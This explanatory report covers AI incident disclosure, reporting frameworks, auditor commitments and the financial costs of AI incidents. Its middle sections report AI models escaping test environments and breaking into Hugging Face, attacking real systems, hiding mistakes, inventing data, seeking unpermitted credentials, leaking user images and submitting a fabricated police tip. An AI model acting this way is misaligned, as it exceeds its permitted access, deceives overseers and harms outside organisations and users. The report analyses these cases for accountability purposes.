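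*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) started with 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of AI systems in use. It excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 entries.

The researchers compared each incident with provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. They used software to search the news reports and database fields for signs that a company had done what each provision describes. For example, they treated words such as "recall" and "shutdown" as signs that the company had withdrawn a system.

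The researchers found no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9 per cent of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 was relevant. Companies seemed better at reacting once the harm was known, and recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of all cases, though usually under outside pressure.

The 82.9 per cent figure is better evidence of how little the public record contains about reporting than of how often companies report. It does not mean that companies broke the law in that share of cases, because Article 73 was not yet in force when the incidents happened, and many of them happened outside Europe. Even a company that had filed a perfect report would often have looked non-compliant, because such reports go to an authority and journalists seldom see them. The researchers also did not check the software's decisions against those of legal experts.

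In the study by Mumtaz and colleagues, companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5 per cent showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 per cent of the 456 that outsiders detected. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective single improvement a company can make. But they warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed quietly.

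The comparison is also flawed because the software used the way an incident was detected as one sign that a company complied with the monitoring rule. An incident that the company found itself was therefore likely to count as compliant almost by definition, so the gap between 87.5 and 5.3 per cent is weak evidence of what monitoring achieves. The comparison with the NIST framework may be less affected, and its gap was much smaller, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent.

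Measuring compliance properly would require comparing the reports that authorities received with a list of incidents that required a report. Regulators are in the best position to do this, and they could publish the totals without naming any company.

### OpenAI's voluntary framework

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for a framework for reporting serious incidents and found none. OpenAI published one in September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly affected outside organisations that summer.

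The worst case became public in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and accessed a limited amount of private data there. Although this happened in a test, not in a product, it changed how OpenAI reported incidents.

OpenAI handled another case very differently. Its agents had posted on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts and published a report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

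OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model pursues a task in ways its developer did not intend. It said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which has reporting deadlines, but agreed that a wiki full of agents' posts did not fit the code's categories well. Still, the distinction makes less sense outside the company than inside it, because the wiki's owner has the same posts to clean up whichever team at OpenAI is responsible.

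OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports of past cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review.
2. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days.
3. If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
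4. If it needs a larger investigation, usually because it is complex and involves other organisations, OpenAI takes longer and sets no fixed limit.
5. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

OpenAI goes further than the law by reporting incidents to the public and by including cases in which nobody was hurt. In the first six reports, models hid mistakes, invented data, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites.

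The framework is weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. An intrusion into another company's systems will normally go on the slow track, which has no deadline. The framework allows an early notice but doesn't require one. OpenAI has good reasons for not setting a deadline, since publishing too early could reveal a flaw before the other company has repaired it. But it could still promise to tell the affected organisation within a day or two and to explain any delay in public disclosure after a month.

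The right to appeal to senior leaders would not have helped with the wiki either, if Reuters is correct that the leaders already knew. OpenAI's deadlines, like the legal ones, start only once somebody has noticed and classified the case. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

### The leak of 53 images

The framework's first hard case came within days, on 25 September, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal training and testing systems had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had identified 53 instances. The links were not publicly listed. OpenAI had got most of the images removed, but some were still online.

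The images came from people who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. An internal process had therefore harmed users of the public product, most of whom probably didn't imagine that an agent might handle their pictures. Business customers were protected unless an administrator had opted in, because OpenAI excludes their data from training by default.

OpenAI was right to announce the leak before it had finished removing the images. An announcement can attract people who want to find the pictures, but unlisted links are hard to find, and waiting would have kept users from acting. A public total is not enough, though, because someone who uploaded a photograph of a rash or a passport needs to know whether theirs was one of the 53.

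None of the AI-specific rules in the table clearly covers such a leak, but the GDPR might if any of the 53 images came from users in Europe. It requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours and, in some cases, to tell the people affected.

OpenAI said it had also notified dozens of organisations whose websites or services its agents might have affected, and that a full investigation could take months.

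### The false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures show how much disclosure depends on detection. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company searched its own records for similar events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Some of the models attacked real systems. The models in these tests lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

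Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for these tests, but the configuration error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a less dramatic set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These involved actions on outside websites, some of them belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

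One of the cases involved a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a police page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

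The police said that the tip was dated 18 July and that their system had flagged it as spam, so nobody investigated it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The public found out after 83 days.

Anthropic says that the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. This seems true of the tip, but the company can't take credit, because the police's spam filter blocked it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. The case was a near miss even under the AI Incident Database's fairly strict test, since something outside the AI system prevented the harm.

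No law in the table would have required Anthropic to report the tip, so its disclosure supports the voluntary approach, though the delay is a reason not to rely on it. The police statement doesn't show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip and how much came after. If most of it came before, a promise to publish within 12 business days would have made little difference, whereas better monitoring of the test or blocking live forms would have helped. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

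The case also shows the limits of calling an incident "internal". The word describes why the developer was running the model, but detectives who were not part of any test might have read the tip.

### Tens of thousands of cases

Published reports cover only a small part of what companies are examining. On 26 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The day before, her report on the image leak had cited a Reuters figure of roughly two dozen incidents that OpenAI had found by mid-September.

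The two numbers are hard to compare. The larger one covers at least two companies and combines internal tests with real-world events. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and some tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm.

Companies also run many tests. If a developer runs 500,000 tests and the model does something problematic in 4 per cent of them, that makes 20,000 incidents before any customer has used the product. In Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape the test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, but only in tests where it could not complete the task any other way. Customers would rarely put it in that position.

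The total therefore can't show how dangerous released products are. To make it useful, companies would need to publish separate counts for public use, internal use and tests, along with the number of runs in each. They would also need to say how many cases affected someone outside the company, because a hundred intrusions into real websites matter more than 20,000 failed attempts to leave a sealed environment.

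### Outside auditors

In late September 2026 the leaders of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, as The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported. The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to in December:

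| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

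None of these commitments requires companies to report incidents. But an auditor could address a weakness shared by the reporting laws, which let the company decide what qualifies. For example, the auditor could randomly sample 200 cases from a company's internal list and judge independently which ones it should have reported. If the company had reported 10 of them and the auditor thought it should have reported 30, outsiders could estimate how many incidents were going unreported.

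Whether anything like this happens depends on details the commitments leave open. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may want to keep the company as a client. The audits will be much more informative if the auditors can see raw incident records and publish at least a summary.

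### Does openness punish the honest developer?

Publishing incidents can put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have equally faulty products, but one publishes 40 incidents and the other publishes none. Customers and journalists can easily conclude that the first company is the more dangerous one, and lawyers can use its reports against it. If that happens, other companies learn to disclose less.

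In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises a candid report about a misbehaving internal model that OpenAI had temporarily taken offline. He says that OpenAI did not share the report from its official account because it feared the report would look like self-promotional hype. Companies that disclose incidents can apparently expect to be accused of boasting as well as criticized for the failure. After the Hugging Face disclosure, 15 American states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general reportedly began investigating. Those inquiries are justified, since another company was the victim, but executives elsewhere will have noticed them and may be more reluctant to disclose incidents.

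The argument depends, however, on the incident staying secret if the company says nothing. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki, but outsiders found the posts anyway, and it then had to explain both the incident and its silence. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $1 million in lost business and that being exposed after hiding it costs $5 million. Silence is then cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. Thousands of posts on a public website are quite likely to be found. When a model hides its mistakes in an internal test, however, the only traces are in the developer's own logs, so the developer can be fairly sure that nobody else will find them. A self-interested company therefore has reason to disclose mainly the incidents that outsiders could discover on their own.

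A company that reports incidents confidentially to a regulator avoids most of the bad publicity, and the regulator can compare it with its rivals. California's SB 53, for example, exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and, from 2027, requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries each year. But people who could protect themselves may not hear about an incident in time. Incidents should therefore never be kept secret from their victims. The owner of a hacked website needs to know at once, even if the public learns only that one such case occurred that year.

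Developers can also share reports with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This lets one company fix a weakness that another has found without publicizing it. But the agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover an update that makes a model flatter users, or a false tip to the police. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement, and saw no public sign that xAI shared such information with other companies.

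Neither arrangement helps much if only conscientious companies take part. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company hoped its framework would inform "shared standards and regulations". Requiring every company to report would remove most of the disadvantage of being honest, because a company with no reports would have to explain why it had found nothing. The requirement would have to cover near misses and intrusions as well as catastrophes. Regulators would also have to check how thoroughly each company looks for incidents, because otherwise the company with the worst monitoring would still have the cleanest record.

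## What incidents cost the developer

A developer that keeps an incident secret may avoid bad publicity, but it still has to repair the product and may lose customers or face a lawsuit. Published estimates of these losses often combine money a company has paid with sums that somebody has only guessed, claimed or threatened.

| Cost | Example | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Alphabet lost $100 billion on the day Reuters reported an error by its Bard chatbot | The fall is certain, but the error's share of it is an estimate |
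| Lost customers | Users said they had cancelled Claude Code | Individual claims, with no total from the company |
| Legal liability | Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 | Exact |
| Fines | Up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover under the EU AI Act | A legal maximum |
| Distribution | Apple removed Talkie from its App Store | The removal is certain, but the lost revenue is not public |
| Insurance | Insurers may exclude generative AI from ordinary policies | No total |
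| Staff time and delay | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | No public figure |

Company filings rarely show what an AI incident cost. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's official filings for the following 12 months. The filings specifically disclosed only four incidents. The largest reported effects were about $304 million at Zillow, which had used a pricing algorithm to buy houses, and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise. Neither case involved a chatbot, and companies are most likely to disclose incidents that hurt their finances, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical cost.

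*RealHarm* (2025) examined failures of language-model applications from the point of view of the businesses using them. Damage to reputation was the most common harm, and financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. The sample came from public reports, which cover embarrassing failures more often than quiet, expensive ones.

### How an event study works

A company's shares may fall after an incident because the whole market fell that day. An event study tries to remove this effect by calculating the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return expected from the market:

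abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's. The number *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is its average return when the market doesn't move. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) estimates both from about a year of daily returns, ending two days before the event so that the event doesn't affect the estimates. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

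### Bard and Gemini

In February 2023 Google published a promotional video in which Bard gave a wrong answer about which telescope first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, according to Coulter and Bensinger's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* reports that the shares fell 7 per cent that day and just over 4 per cent on Thursday, a total loss of about $160 billion.

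The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1 per cent that Wednesday. If Alphabet normally moves in step with the index (*α* = 0 and *β* = 1), its abnormal return was about −6 per cent, or a loss of roughly $85 billion of market value.

Other news may also have contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares. Coulter and Bensinger also mention a Google event that "failed to dazzle" and investors' fear that the company was losing ground to Microsoft, which had just announced its new Bing chatbot. iTnews Asia's *Alphabet shares dive after Google's Bard makes mistake in ad* reports that Microsoft's shares rose around 3 per cent that day before giving up some of the gain. Daily prices can't separate these causes, but minute-by-minute prices might help if investors learned of the error and the disappointing event at different times.

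The Gemini dispute a year later is somewhat easier to analyse. Google paused the chatbot's images of people on 22 February 2024. According to Dow Jones data in *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, Alphabet's shares then fell 5.4 per cent, taking nearly $97 billion off its value of $1.798 trillion. The S&P 500 fell 0.3 per cent over the same period and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 0.6 per cent. With the same simple assumptions, the abnormal return is

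−5.4 − (−0.3) = −5.1 per cent

or about $92 billion. Using the Nasdaq instead gives −4.8 per cent, or about $86 billion.

Even this calculation is imperfect, because the index includes Alphabet. The company made up roughly 4 per cent of the S&P 500, so its own fall accounted for about 0.2 points of the index's 0.3-point fall. An incident can also move the share prices of rivals in the index. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel raising the share price of its competitor AMD. An index that includes AMD would then make Intel's abnormal loss look larger than it was.

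Ordinary variation could also explain a move of this size. If Alphabet's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent a day and the period covers four trading days, the standard deviation for the whole period is 3 per cent. Chance alone would then produce a move of at least 5.1 per cent, up or down, about 9 per cent of the time. The fall on Monday 26 February stands out more. Nairametrics (2024) describes it as the largest percentage drop that day among S&P 500 companies worth more than $50 billion. But Google had paused the feature the previous Thursday, so investors already knew about the pause. They may have been reacting to the growing criticism, to Gemini's other controversial answers or to wider doubts about Google's AI.

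Journalists are also more likely to calculate an incident's effect on market value when the shares have fallen. Alphabet accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla matched, so two famous falls are weak evidence of how share prices usually react.

### Studies of more companies

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 per cent at five American financial companies. The wider financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. With only five companies, one large loss can dominate the average. If four fell by 5 per cent and one by 85 per cent, the average would be −21 per cent. The companies were also financial firms rather than AI developers, and a short-term return can't show whether the loss lasted.

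A study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found that share prices reacted less to an incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, or companies that disclose risks may differ in other ways.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns from other shares. The results varied by type of risk. News about a risk isn't always bad for investors, which complicates the test. Peaks in coverage of misinformation, for instance, tended to coincide with clearer policy and regulation. The study measures how the market prices a general risk, so it can't show what a particular company's mistake cost.

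There is good evidence that an incident can coincide with a large fall in a company's share price, but much weaker evidence about the average effect or how long it lasts. The loss falls on shareholders, and it hurts the company mainly when it needs to use its shares to raise money, buy another business or pay employees.

### Customers, distribution and delay

Customer losses are hard to estimate from outside because developers seldom publish how many customers cancel. Suppose a fault causes 6,000 people to cancel subscriptions of $20 a month, and each would otherwise have stayed for another year. The developer loses $1.44 million in revenue but saves the cost of running the model for them. Losing one large business customer could easily cost more.

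ChatGPT kept growing despite the flattering update and the removal of GPT-4o. Its weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to more than 800 million in October, so any customers who left over these incidents were too few to reverse the growth.

A developer can lose new customers even when existing ones are loyal, as when Apple's removal of Talkie stopped new downloads from the App Store. If an app loses 10 per cent of its users each month and gains as many new ones, half of them through the App Store, its removal from the store would shrink its user base by about 5 per cent in the first month.

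Delays can also cost a developer money gradually. Google expected to restore Gemini's images of people within weeks, but began doing so only in late August 2024, about six months after the pause, starting with paying users. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 in November, about a month after the planned launch. A month's delay may cost less than a month's sales because many customers will wait, but the loss is greater if customers sign long contracts with competitors in the meantime.

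Staff time is usually easier to estimate. If 20 engineers spend 20 working days on an incident and each costs the company $2,000 a day, the investigation costs $800,000. The company also loses whatever the engineers would otherwise have built.

### Liability for what a chatbot says

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the chatbot told him to buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this argument "a remarkable submission".

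In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Rivers found that the airline had negligently given false information. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that everything on its website was accurate, including its chatbot's answers. It had failed to do so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

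The sum is small because one customer sued over one trip. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 10,000 people and each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would be about C$6.5 million. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. A company that lets a chatbot answer customers on its behalf should pay for the chatbot's mistakes, just as it would for a human agent's.

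Developers have a better defence when nobody relies on the false statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe or publish it. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and because Walters had not shown any harm. Such a warning would be a weaker defence on an airline's website, where the chatbot is meant to give customers the airline's own rules.

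The two rulings don't settle who pays for more serious harm. The pending suits over suicide and violence could lead to much larger awards, but their central claims are still allegations. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is less clear that this protection covers what a company's own model writes.

### Fines

The largest fines the law allows far exceed the cost of an ordinary incident. Allmendinger and colleagues list penalties of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for AI practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, and up to 6 per cent of turnover under the Digital Services Act. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, those maximums are $700 million and $600 million. A $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 would be less than an hour's revenue for the same company.

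European regulators may impose less than the maximum, and the proceedings over Grok have yet to show what they will impose for mass abuse of an AI feature. Private settlements can also be large. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over face recognition. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut the feature down eight months after a court approved the settlement. The case concerned how the product normally worked, so better reliability would not have prevented it.

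### Insurance

Businesses usually insure against injuries, property damage and certain claims such as defamation through a general liability policy. Many older policies don't mention AI, which Rosanes (2026) warns could lead to disputes over claims in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that explicitly excludes generative AI.

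*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of an AI exclusion. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to the separate part of the cover for products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage from it.

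By April, several of the largest insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of filings with state regulators found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but those records don't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that it may not become clear how widely the exclusions are used until policies come up for renewal.

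Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional work, and that most businesses had not checked theirs. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies either, and that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in the problem, but a firewall would plausibly do little to stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

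Munich Re has sold specialist insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no "admitted" product replaces the excluded cover. An admitted insurer is licensed by the state, which usually protects customers if the insurer fails.

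Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one faulty model can affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and each has a 1 per cent chance of an AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still 100, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of receiving 10,000 claims that year.

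### Will the market discipline careless developers?

If incidents are expensive enough, developers should take care even without much regulation. For this to work, people have to hear about failures and know whose product failed. Customers also have to be able to leave, and the developer has to lose more from the failure than it gained by releasing the product early.

Embarrassing failures of popular chatbots become known quickly, but companies seldom reveal them. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with companies' filings, the companies reported 33, or 1.7 per cent. The other incidents were still public, since they came from public databases, but failures that companies repair privately may never become known. Some public incidents also don't cause the controversy one would expect, as Richards (2025) found in a study of 962 incidents, *From Incidents to Insights*.

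People can easily identify the company when ChatGPT insults somebody, but not when a criminal uses an unknown tool to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. In the collection that Allmendinger and colleagues started from, 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of misuse by malicious actors, about 45 per cent, had no company listed as the AI's provider or deployer. Even customers may blame the wrong thing, as when Claude Code users spent weeks looking for faults in their own work. A business's customers may not know which company's model it uses.

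A person who pays monthly for a chatbot can switch to another within minutes, but a company that has built its software around one model may need months to test a replacement. Some of the people who suffer most, such as the women whom Grok users undressed in generated images, cannot leave because they were never customers. Customers may also like the fault itself, as when they preferred GPT-4o's flattering replies in A/B tests.

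The effect on investors is similarly uneven. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Few people can sue or withhold payment when a harm falls on everyone, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than companies omitting costs they expected.

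Whether an early release makes financial sense depends on how likely a scandal is as well as how much it would cost. If releasing a product a month early earns $50 million and adds a 10 per cent chance of a scandal, the developer gains on average unless the scandal costs more than $500 million. Zillow and Cruise each lost less than that. Alphabet's value fell by far more, but those falls count as a cost of the incidents only if the incidents caused them and the losses lasted.

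Alphabet's share price shows little sign of lasting damage. It rose 250 per cent from the end of 2022 to the start of 2026, a period that includes both the Bard and the Gemini incidents, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). It might have risen further without the incidents, so they may still have cost the company money. But that record gives managers little reason to conclude that one bad launch ruins a large company.

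Developers may even have learned the opposite lesson from the Bard case. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and that worry may have caused part of the fall in its share price. A company that responds to that worry will release its next product sooner.

Better information can strengthen the market's effect. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies reduced gaps in their systems' accuracy after an independent audit published those gaps. They also note that Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles, Meta's closure of face recognition and Snap's new chatbot safeguards followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

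Market pressure is therefore most useful against frequent, visible faults that annoy paying customers, such as a coding assistant that forgets its work. It gives developers much less reason to prevent rare disasters or harm to people outside the market, so the law has to make developers pay for those.

### Large developers, small developers and their business customers

The same incident can be a minor expense for one company and fatal for another.

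| Cost | Large developer | Small developer | Business that builds on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | Can fall by billions while the company stays solvent | May be unable to raise its next round of funding | Depends on how central the AI is to its business |
| Customers | Can absorb many cancellations | May depend on one or two contracts | Can lose customers because of its supplier's fault |
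| Legal claims | Can afford years of litigation | May run out of money before a ruling | Often has to answer to its own customers first |
| Distribution | May own a search engine or social network | Often depends on app stores | Also depends on the developer keeping the model available |
| Insurance | Can cover many losses itself | Has to find specialist cover or take the risk | May discover an exclusion in its ordinary policy |

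A $5 million loss is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and half of annual revenue for one that earns $10 million. The EU AI Act partly accounts for this difference by applying the lower of two maximum fines to small and medium-sized companies, and the higher to larger ones. Where the maximums are 7 per cent of turnover and €35 million, a startup with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €1.4 million. Damages are not reduced in this way, because an injured person needs the same medical care whatever the size of the company responsible.

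Businesses that build on someone else's model can be in the worst position. They promise their customers a working service but can't inspect the model, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that the provider can change it without telling them. Suppose a shop pays $2,000 a month for the model behind its chatbot, and the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. If a bad update costs the shop $200,000, it can recover at most $24,000 from the provider and must cover the other $176,000 itself or through insurance. Before launching the chatbot, the shop should compare the contract's limit with its insurance exclusions, because the insurance may not cover the losses that the provider doesn't.
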